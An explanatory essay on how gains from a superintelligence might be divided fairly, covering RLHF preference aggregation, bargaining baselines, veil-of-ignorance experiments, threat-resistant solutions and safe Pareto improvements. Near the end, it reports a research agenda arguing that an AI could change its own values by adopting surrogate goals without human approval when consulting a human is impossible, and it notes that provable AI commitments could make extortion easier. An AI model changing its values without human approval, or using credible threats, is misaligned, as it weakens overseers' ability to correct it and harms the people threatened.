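Companies train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward function to all these judgements, which hides disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the choice between serving the average user and protecting the worst-off group to the old dispute between Harsanyi and John Rawls. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists both approaches and a few that use Nash bargaining. It finds that the results depend strongly on the chosen rule and warns that people may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

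Nash learning from human feedback, a popular method, is named for the Nash equilibrium it is designed to find, not the Nash bargain. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes two copies of a model competing to give the answer that more of the population prefers, with the equilibrium model winning at least half the time against any rival. The method has no baseline, so if 51% of users prefer one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium model always gives that answer, regardless of how it affects the other 49%.

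Nash learning does have a guarantee about average welfare. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it, so a model trained on comparisons can miss the answers with the highest average utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how much welfare can be lost this way in the worst case. Under certain assumptions, no method can keep the worst-case loss below a particular limit, and Nash learning comes close to that limit. But the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, and a subgroup may do much worse. Giving each group its own model solves this only if the groups don't overlap, since a user who belongs to several groups still receives one set of answers.

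Other work keeps the objectives separate during training. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) estimates a separate value for each of K objectives and combines them through a negotiation procedure. It also subtracts a penalty from every objective as the model moves away from a reference model. The penalty discourages large changes, but any one objective can still fall below its starting level, so the reference model is not a baseline in the bargaining sense. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining the rewards of different groups of users.

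Learning more about what people value can benefit them more than choosing a better rule for dividing resources. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, two people bargain over a single resource and each get half. If the resource turns out to have two aspects, and one person cares only about the first while the other cares only about the second, the Nash solution moves from (½, ½) to (1, 1), so both people get twice as much. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules would also choose (1, 1).

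## Judging whether the gains are divided fairly

A bargaining rule divides what an AI adds and leaves people what they would have had without it. If those amounts would have been very unequal, some will object that no division of the gains can make the result fair.

In another invented example, Ann would have 90 units of resources and Ben would have 10 without a superintelligence. The superintelligence adds 900 units and can divide them in any way.

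| Division | Ann ends with | Ben ends with | Ann gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 540 | 460 | 450 | 450 |
| Proportional gains | 900 | 100 | 810 | 90 |
| Equal holdings | 500 | 500 | 410 | 490 |

All three divisions are Pareto improvements and none of them wastes anything, so the Pareto test cannot choose between them.

Bargaining rules do choose, but their choice depends on how much people benefit from extra resources. If every unit is worth the same to both people, Nash's rule selects equal gains. A poor person usually benefits more from an extra unit than a rich person does, and economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which makes every doubling of someone's resources equally valuable. On that assumption:

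- Equal gains in utility multiply both people's resources by ten, which gives Ann 900 and Ben 100.
- Nash's rule gives Ann about 645 and Ben about 355.
- The largest total utility comes from giving each of them 500.

Ben gets less under the first two rules, although many people would expect a rule that recognises his greater need to give him more. A few units multiply his resources many times over, so they count as a large gain. Anyone who thinks Ben's smaller share is unfair has to choose a different rule or a different starting point.

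### Gauthier, Rawls and Barry on the starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that moral rules are the terms on which rational, self-interested people would agree to cooperate. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, and the baseline from which they bargain excludes anything they gained that way.

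If Ann's family took 30 of her 90 units from Ben's family, the corrected baseline is 60 for Ann and 40 for Ben. Equal gains then give Ann 510 and Ben 490, and proportional gains give Ann 600 and Ben 400. The correction gives Ben 30 more units under equal gains but 300 more under proportional gains.

Gauthier's defence of the proviso is partly practical. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides gain compared with slavery, but once the masters give up the power to force them, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. This argument is weaker if a superintelligence enforces the bargain, since the former slaves could not stop serving, but the moral objection to rewarding force still applies.

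Designers who accept the proviso would have to correct the no-superintelligence baseline for theft, conquest and coercion. They would need to decide how far back to look, and what to do if Ann honestly bought her land from a thief's grandson. The proviso also leaves many inequalities in place. If Ann is richer because of talent or good luck, and this made nobody worse off, Ben still starts with 10.

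A corrected baseline can leave Ann worse off than she would be without the AI. Under equal gains, she gets 60 plus half of what the AI adds, which exceeds the 90 she would have without it only if the AI adds more than 60. Large gains make it possible to correct an old injustice and still achieve a Pareto improvement, but we may have to choose between the two if the gains are modest.

John Rawls rejected bargaining from people's actual positions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that it gives "to each according to his threat advantage". He was discussing R. B. Braithwaite's example of a trumpeter and a pianist, neighbors who disturb each other's playing. The pianist would rather have silence than have both play at once, while the trumpeter would rather have the noise. Braithwaite's solution gives the trumpeter about three evenings in five because he has less to fear if they fail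 to agree. Rawls thought the calculation lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

Nash's rule with logarithmic utility has the same feature, although nobody has threatened Ben. He gets 355 units instead of 500 because he would be poor without a deal.

Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. He argued that they would allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst off. When the AI has a fixed amount to distribute, this principle requires equal holdings. If giving Ann more made the economy so productive that Ben ended up with 550, Rawls would allow the inequality.

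This principle does not take the no-superintelligence baseline into account, so it can leave someone below that baseline. If the AI added only 60 units, equal holdings would be 80 each, and Ann would lose 10. She gains from equal holdings only if the AI adds more than 80 units. Rawls also meant his principle for the institutions of a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked rich nations to help poor ones become well governed but did not require them to equalise wealth. Designers who applied his principle to the whole world would go further than he did.

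Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) distinguishes two ideas of justice that bear on the choice. Under justice as mutual advantage, fair terms are those that self-interested people would accept because each does better with an agreement than without one, so stronger parties can expect more. Under justice as impartiality, fair terms are those that people could accept whatever their bargaining strength. Barry defended impartiality, objecting that mutual advantage guarantees nothing to people who have nothing to offer in return, such as those with severe disabilities and future generations.

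Dalrymple's proposal draws on both ideas. Its no-superintelligence baseline reflects people's existing wealth and power, as mutual advantage requires. But the proposal also counts every citizen as a party, including people who could neither help nor obstruct a project, and whom the project would have no reason to include out of self-interest alone. Some game theorists include more fairness in "mutual advantage" than Barry does. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, lists an equitable distribution of gains among the properties that writers have expected of a mutually advantageous outcome. Even if the gains are distributed equitably, Ben's is still measured from 10 and Ann's from 90.

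Designers could use the no-superintelligence baseline only as a minimum, and divide everything above it by an impartial rule. Ann would keep her guaranteed 90 units but could not use them to claim a larger share of the other 900. This seems the best way to answer Rawls's complaint while still letting governments see that they will not lose by joining. A government that expects a bigger share under some other rule may still hold out for that rule.

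### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. Harsanyi assumed that they would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and would maximise their expected utility. As *Justice After Identity* (2026) explains, these assumptions lead to utilitarianism instead of Rawls's principle.

For Ann and Ben, the two views agree as long as the total is fixed and utility is logarithmic, because 500 each is best under both. They can differ if an equal split makes the total smaller. If the AI could give them either 420 each or 600 and 400, Rawls would choose 420 each, but a person with logarithmic utility and an equal chance of being either of them would choose 600 and 400.

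In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposed choosing principles for AI from behind the veil of ignorance. The people behind it would not know their place in society or their own moral beliefs. He expected them to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so a principle that suits a personal assistant may not suit a system that shapes the future of the world.

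Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in a game about harvesting trees. Participants played in groups of four and earned more for a bigger harvest. The fields in each group ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant would add to some members' harvests, and each participant chose whether it should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

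This is close to Ann and Ben's situation. The AI adds to an unequal starting position and takes nothing from anyone, so neither principle leaves a player below the baseline.

The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies and kept 2,101 after removing those who failed comprehension tests or met other exclusion criteria. The next table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off.

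| Study | Version of the game | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same, with a larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Played live on screen | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

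An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and both are far below the first study's result.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people kept to their choice. After the round, they randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off but would now earn more under the other principle, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now earn more by helping the worst off, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group repeated their choice. The second choice was hypothetical,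 so keeping to a principle did not reduce anyone's earnings.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that people behind the veil favour the worst off more out of concern for fairness than out of fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally describe the choice as fair.

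*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) separates the two motives more cleanly. Participants choose an investment for themselves, and they also choose how to distribute wealth in a group without knowing their own place in it. Both choices expose them to exactly the same gamble over their own wealth, so any difference between the choices must come from their views about other people. Participants showed distinct types of social preference, which were unrelated to their attitudes to risk.

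The fifth study limits what designers can conclude, because the veil had no detectable effect once the researchers removed the words describing who would benefit. According to the literature summary in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), several studies find that people choose differently before they know their role, while others find little or no difference. Where the veil has an effect, it makes choices more generous on average.

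UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which asking people to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance made them less selfish but more polarised. People who believed in equality and people who believed in efficiency moved in opposite directions, and telling them how their peers behaved did not bring them closer together. A veil may therefore remove self-interest from a dispute while sharpening the disagreement about fairness.

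People may also be less willing to share when lifespans differ. In a 2025 study by Krieger and colleagues, support for redistribution behind a veil of ignorance fell when participants learned that poorer people die younger, and also when redistribution wasted some of the money. This description comes from an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record planned experiments. The registered replication was due to run from April to June 2026. If a superintelligence extended some lives before others, it could create much larger differences in lifespan.

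Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' studies could not choose equal gains, proportional gains or a minimum for everyone. In experiments reported in *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer let groups of students discuss four principles behind a veil of ignorance. Most groups wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). Of the 33 AI groups, 29 chose the same principle, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The AI groups failed to agree in 9% of cases, compared with 21% for the human groups.

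The agents' choices changed with the language of their instructions and with whether they ran on Chinese or American models. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models rarely choose the divisions that minimise inequality, and that their preferences may not match people's. Designers should not ask AI agents to stand in for humanity behind the veil of ignorance, even though a machine has no wealth to protect. *Justice After Identity* points out that a rich person may also find it hard to forget a lifetime of being rich.

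The students' favourite principle does not settle Ann and Ben's case either. The average is 500 in all three divisions, so if the guaranteed minimum is 100 or less, all three are equally good.

### Why very large gains make agreement easier

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous gains should change how rivals think about conflict. He calls a future in which nearly everyone gains greatly "Paretotopia". If each doubling of resources adds the same value, most of the benefit comes from getting some share of the growth, and the exact size of that share matters much less.

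With logarithmic utility, multiplying someone's resources by a million raises their utility by ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. Giving up half of the result lowers it by ln(2) ≈ 0.69, or about 5% of the gain. The next table compares smaller gains. Its last column shows how likely a party must be to win everything for fighting to be better than accepting half, assuming the loser keeps what it has today.

| Resources could grow by a factor of | Value of taking everything | Cost of giving up half | Chance of winning needed to prefer a fight |
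|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 30% of the gain | 70% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10% of the gain | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5% of the gain | 95% |

If losing also meant destruction, the party would need to be even surer of winning.

Large gains also shrink the dispute over fairness. If the AI multiplied Ann and Ben's combined resources by a million, moving from proportional gains to equal holdings would reduce Ann's utility gain by about 4% and raise Ben's by about 12%. Ann would still have reason to object, but much less reason to risk the whole agreement.

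Bostrom and colleagues use similar reasoning to recommend that the parties agree in advance to share the gains, as a kind of insurance. Nobody knows who will build a superintelligence, so the parties are already behind a partial veil of ignorance. If two countries each have an even chance of taking a millionfold gain, the gamble is worth 6.9 to each of them in logarithmic utility, while an agreement to share is worth 13.1. They think most people feel the same way about power, and would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The parties need to sign before the winner is obvious, because a country that is 99% sure of winning would do better to refuse.

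The argument depends heavily on how people's utility rises with their resources. If it rises with the square root of resources, giving up half of a millionfold increase loses about 29% of the utility gain, compared with 5% if utility is logarithmic. In Treutlein's model of two kinds of agent who cannot communicate, the gains from trade also shrink more slowly with logarithmic utility than with square-root utility as each kind becomes less confident that the other exists.

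### What abundance cannot settle

Economic growth does not increase the total amount of status available. Suppose Ann cares only about her share of all wealth, which starts at 90%. Equal gains would reduce it to 54% and equal holdings to 50%, so she would consider both worse than a world without the AI, even though she would be more than five times as rich. If Ben also cares only about his share, no division is a Pareto improvement, however much wealth the AI adds. Most people care about more than status, but rulers and founders of large companies may care about it a great deal, and a project most needs their cooperation.

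An AI cannot create more of a particular piece of land. Two states that claim the same valley may each accept something else in its place, unless they regard the land as sacred. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. An AI that offered such people a thousand times their present wealth might therefore make agreement harder, and it could not apologize on the other side's behalf.

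Some values are satisfied in direct proportion to the resources devoted to them. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible has a use for every star, and Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars within reach. Giving up half of those stars would halve the value such a person could achieve.

A bargain can be easier to reach when some people have modest wants, because they need little to be satisfied. Suppose that one person has logarithmic utility, another values every unit equally, and each starts with 1 unit. If the AI raises the total to a million, Nash's rule gives the person with logarithmic utility only about 8% of it. That is still about 81,000 times what they started with, and it gives them about 82% of the largest utility gain possible for them. Both people would probably be pleased with the deal. But a division of 92 to 8 looks unfair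 if people have an equal claim to the resources of space, and the rule gives everyone a reason to pretend that their wants are unlimited.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

Existing proposals are mostly about money and are much simpler than a bargain over everything people value. They also differ in who would end up worse off than in the no-superintelligence baseline.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three criteria for allocating the benefits:

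- Universal benefit gives a share to everyone exposed to the risk.
- Epsilon-magnanimity uses a tiny fraction of total resources to satisfy values that are cheap to satisfy and that few people oppose.
- Continuity avoids needless concentration of wealth and power, and needless reshuffling of who has them.

Universal benefit compensates people for being exposed to the risk, because those who die cannot be compensated afterward. This supports a payment to each person, but it does not determine how large the payment must be to make the risk worth taking.

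One proposed example of epsilon-magnanimity is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, this income would cost 5% of output. Most people alive today would gain, but a surgeon who earned $200,000 and lost her job to an AI would not, unless cheaper goods and better medicine made up the difference. Designers could close this gap by guaranteeing each person at least the income they would have had without a superintelligence. Paying everyone their 2017 income would take at most 2% of the larger economy, or at most 4% if ordinary growth would have doubled incomes by then.

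Losses of power are harder to repair. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Citizens would still depend on the government. Someone with a generous income but no political influence might well be below the baseline by their own values, and continuity is the only one of the three criteria that addresses this.

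In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI developers commit, before they know whether they will succeed, to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. A company whose profits equalled 20% of gross world product would give away about a third of them.

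Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. The windfall clause leaves the AI working for the company and shares the proceeds afterwards. It therefore does little for people whom the AI harms without making its owner extraordinarily rich. If competition keeps profits low, AI could replace millions of workers and lower prices for customers without any company reaching the clause's profit threshold. The displaced workers would be below the baseline, and the clause would pay them nothing.

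OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 instead left the company's non-profit foundation with about 26% of the shares, so the foundation benefits whether or not profits reach a threshold. But the foundation decides how to spend the money, and nobody outside it is entitled to any, including people who lose their jobs to the company's products.

In a set of policy ideas published in April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund would benefit Americans who own no shares, but not a call-centre worker in Manila whose employer replaces her with an American AI system. An equal dividend also might not make up for what a highly paid American loses.

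In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That is less than 40 cents per person worldwide. Spending on skills can achieve more than the same amount in cash, but the fund is far too small to compensate a country that loses a major export industry. The call-centre worker would need a cross-border guarantee, paid for by countries or companies that gain from replacing her.

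## Keeping threats from shaping the bargain

If Ann says she will hurt Ben, she might want him to suffer, as the fanatics in earlier examples want heretics to suffer, or she might only want him to pay her not to do it. In the first case she has a hostile preference, and she would hurt him even if nobody could respond to it. In the second she is making a threat, which she would rather not carry out, because doing so usually leaves her worse off and gains her nothing once Ben has refused.

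Malice and threats need different remedies. Learning and reflecting more might remove a hatred that rests on a mistake, but a well-informed person may still gain by making threats. If everyone knew that Ben never gives in to threats, Ann would have no reason to threaten him, whereas a sadist would hurt him anyway.

### Changing the baseline in advance

The no-superintelligence baseline blocks threats that rely on the AI. Ann gains nothing by threatening that the AI will ruin Ben if he refuses her terms, because an AI limited to improvements on that baseline would never do it. But people can still change the baseline before the AI exists.

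In the running example, Ann would have 30 points and Ben 10 without a superintelligence. The AI can divide 130 points between them in any way, and the Nash bargaining solution gives them 75 and 55. Suppose each can spend 2 points on weapons that would reduce the other's total by 8 points in a world without superintelligence.

| Who arms | Baseline | Total to divide | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
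| Nobody | 30 and 10 | 130 | 75 and 55 |
| Only Ann | 28 and 2 | 128 | 77 and 51 |
| Only Ben | 22 and 8 | 128 | 71 and 57 |
| Both | 20 and 0 | 126 | 73 and 53 |

Each side gains by arming, whatever the other does. But if both arm, both end up 2 points worse off than if neither had, even though neither ever uses its weapons. In this example, arming benefits a side whenever the damage its weapons could do is more than twice what it gives up to arm.

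Starting a rival AI project can have the same effect if the baseline includes rivals. When a rival had a 30% chance of leaving both Ann and Ben with nothing, Ben's share rose from 55 to 58 because Ann had more to lose. Ben could therefore gain by starting a reckless project himself. A strict no-superintelligence baseline removes that incentive because it excludes the rival's superintelligence, but it would still count any ordinary AI weapons the project produced.

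Designers could set the baseline to the world as it was on a date before anyone expected a bargain. Weapons built later would not count, but a state that was already heavily armed would keep its advantage. Alternatively, the AI could estimate what each party would have done if it had never heard of the bargain. This would let a state count weapons it needed for other reasons, but every state would claim to have needed all of its weapons. A baseline that assumes respect for boundaries avoids having to judge why a state built its weapons, because it gives no credit for the power to attack.

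### Nash's threat game

In his original model, Nash took the baseline as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose it. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, describe this kind of model as having two steps:

1. Each party commits to a threat, which is what it will do if they reach no agreement.
2. The outcome of those threats becomes the baseline, and a bargaining rule selects an agreement from there.

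Both parties foresee the second step, so they choose threats for their effect on the agreement.

Suppose that peace gives Ann and Ben 5 points each, and that they can transfer points to each other. Ann can instead use force, which would leave her with 4 and Ben with −6. If she commits to using force unless they agree, the baseline is (4, −6). Peace gives them 12 more points in total than this baseline. Splitting that gain equally adds 6 points to each side, leaving Ann with 10 and Ben with 0. Ben therefore transfers 5 points to Ann to keep the peace, and she never carries out the threat.

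In general, if carrying out Ann's threat would reduce her payoff by c and Ben's by h, the threat increases her share by (h − c)/2. Here, the increase is (11 − 1)/2 = 5.

The result depends on Ann's ability to commit to her threat. Once Ben has refused, she would get 5 by keeping the peace and only 4 by using force, so he might not believe her. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. An AI that could prove what it is programmed to do might make its threats fully credible, which would make extortion easier.

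### The CoCo value

Several economists proposed solutions to this kind of problem, and Kalai and Kalai show that the main ones agree when two parties can make side payments. They call the common answer the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value and calculate it by splitting the game into a shared part and a contested part. Each party gets half of the total in the shared part, and in the contested part it gets half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's.

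| Ann's choice | Payoffs | Shared part | Contested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Use force | 4 and −6 | −1 and −1 | 5 and −5 |

In the shared part, both want peace, which gives them 5 each. In the contested part, one person's gain is the other's loss, so Ann would use force and win 5 from Ben. The CoCo value is the sum of the two results, 10 for Ann and 0 for Ben. If A and B are the two parties' payoffs, then in general

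CoCo value = max-max of ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + min-max of ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

where the max-max is the best outcome of the shared part, and the min-max is the result of the contested part when both play as well as possible.

The CoCo value doesn't always reward threats. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives an example in which two players would get 300 and 100 if each did what was best for itself. The most they could get together is 680, which the CoCo value splits into 440 and 240, so each gains 140. Neither player is threatening the other, because both make the same choices in the contested part of the game as they would out of ordinary self-interest.

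Kalai and Kalai recommend the CoCo value to arbitrators and justify it with axioms of efficiency, fairness and stability. They say the contested part sets a payment from the strategically weaker player to the stronger one. Rawls objected to this feature of Braithwaite's solution, and Ben would probably object too, since he would owe the payment only because he is vulnerable.

The formula covers only two parties. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives axioms for a value that applies to any number of parties and reflects their ability to threaten one another.

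### Fallbacks that people would really choose

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that a group that adopts the CoCo value gives its members a reason to invent worse ways to hurt each other. If someone finds an option that costs him nothing and that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, he can demand $500 for not using it. When there are many parties, the calculation considers every way of dividing them into two opposing camps, and a terrible weapon helps its owner's camp in each division.

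Only the CoCo value satisfies a certain list of axioms, so avoiding its result means dropping one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that having more options should never make a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you then get one, the opponent can demand that you sometimes swerve, so the new option hurts you. Under the axiom, choosing not to swerve counts the same as being unable to. But we might refuse to pay someone who had a choice about hurting us, even if we would pay someone who didn't.

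Diffractor instead lets the parties fall back only on actions that each would want to take if negotiations failed. The fallback has to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each party an action and no party can do better by deviating while the others follow their assignments. The parties then choose the outcome with the largest total and share the gain over the fallback equally. The next table compares the results for different versions of Ann's threat.

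| If Ann uses force | CoCo value | Diffractor's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −6 | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 4 and −26 | 20 and −10 | 5 and 5 |
| 6 and −6 | 11 and −1 | 11 and −1 |
| 6 and −26 | 21 and −11 | 21 and −11 |

In the first two rows, Ann would rather keep the peace if talks failed, so under Diffractor's rule her threat gains her nothing, however much it would hurt Ben. In the last two rows, she would gain a point by using force, and the two methods give the same result. Diffractor's rule therefore removes the reward for bluffing, but a very harmful weapon still improves its owner's bargaining position if the owner would gain even slightly from using it.

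Diffractor calls the solution "fairly dissatisfying" and describes two large problems:

- There are usually many correlated equilibria, and no obvious way to choose a fair one. Suppose that in Chicken, a driver who dares gets 5 when the other swerves and gets 1, both get 3 if both swerve, and both get −9 if they crash. Depending on the equilibrium they fall back on, a driver can end up with anything from 1 to 5.
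- With more than two parties, it is unclear how much a group could achieve alone. The answer depends on whether everyone outside the group unites against it, forms smaller teams or acts individually.

One commenter doubted that extreme threats are as empty as Diffractor believes, because a driver who can choose a policy in advance gets a better deal by choosing never to swerve if talks break down. The commenter also noted that Diffractor's rule gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If Ann trains herself to enjoy fighting until force is worth 6 to her instead of 4, her share rises from 5 to 11. A filter that detects only bluffs will miss this tactic because her new preference is sincere.

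A commenter suggested setting the baseline at what actually happens when negotiations fail. This would be fair to parties who have failed to agree before, but when an agreement prevents a war, we never observe the outcome that would serve as the baseline.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) make all parties better off, whatever their original bargaining strategies were. Researchers who work on SPIs try to make failed negotiations less destructive without changing the parties' bargaining power.

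*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative who will decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both claim it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If one claims it and the other only defends its own territory, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If neither claims it, they get 1 each.

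The countries could instead tell their representatives to send the leaders without armies and to treat a clash of leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choices and apparent payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands equally often. But when both leaders claim the desert, the countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because otherwise a country with an army could invade a country without one.

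Suppose each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time. The chance of war is then 1 in 16, and each country can expect 0.75 points, compared with 1 point under the new instructions. The countries don't need to know these odds, since they gain from the change if war was likely and lose nothing if it wasn't. They only have to assume that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

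An ordinary compromise needs more agreement. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both refuse to toss a coin for who gets to dare. Even a driver who expects to lose may claim otherwise to get a better deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this dispute with a "token game". The players write their moves on paper and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

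| Moves | Score if they really play | Score in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every score in the token game is halfway between the original score and 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The improvement is possible because player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a score of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this alone, but it produces the largest total, which the players can share through payments. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made SPIs available much more often. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs that rely on promises other players can check afterwards.

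One party can sometimes deflect a threat by adopting a "surrogate goal". Suppose Ben programs the AI that bargains for him to give a worthless file as much weight as his safety. Ann can now threaten to delete the file instead of attacking Ben. If deleting it leaves her slightly better off than attacking would, she will prefer that threat, and Ben's AI will concede just as often as before. If it refuses 20% of the time, Ben's expected score rises from 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. Ann gains a little too, and she still gets 10 points whenever his AI gives in.

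### Whether each side would choose to take part

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but a party might fear that others will bargain harder once conflict is less dangerous. Parties could also insist on different SPIs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study when each party would adopt an SPI out of self-interest.

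In one example, two people's AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 points and the second person 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution, each assistant runs a program that first bargains as it would have anyway. If the demands clash, the programs compare lists of outcomes that would be better for both and choose one that appears on both lists. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, each party does at least as well by using a program that guarantees both parties their worst payoff among the efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcomes. In the example, each party is guaranteed at least 1 point.

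A party can safely offer this much because its opponent could do at least as well by accepting the party's favourite efficient outcome, and so gains nothing by holding out. Offering more could give the opponent a reason to refuse reasonable deals. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that parties may rationally offer no more than the guarantee.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can read each other's programs and choose their own independently.
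- They don't expect anyone to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.
- If two programs are equally good for a party, it chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.
- When new outcomes that are at least as good for everyone join the list of acceptable ones, the method for choosing among them doesn't make anyone worse off.

The guarantee can be very low. If two countries dispute a territory worth 100 points, one efficient outcome for each country gives all of it to the other, so each is guaranteed only 0. That is still better than a war in which each would lose 50. Diffractor used the same minimum payoffs as the baseline for another bargaining solution in 2022, but did not address how parties would agree on that solution.

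### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2026. The center worries that an early AI, or the people supervising it, could make a commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements later. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible.

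The agenda has three parts. Researchers will test whether current AI models recommend commitments that are incompatible with SPIs. They will study when agents would choose to take part in SPIs, and use the results to persuade AI companies to keep that option open. They will also prepare to delegate research to AI systems, although DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

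DiGiovanni says the 2024 theorem's main algorithm needs revision because it offers the guaranteed minimum unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The obvious fix is to offer the minimum only if the opponent does not bargain harder, but he has not yet confirmed that this works. Unpublished work suggests that the theorem's argument may not require the parties to commit at the same time.

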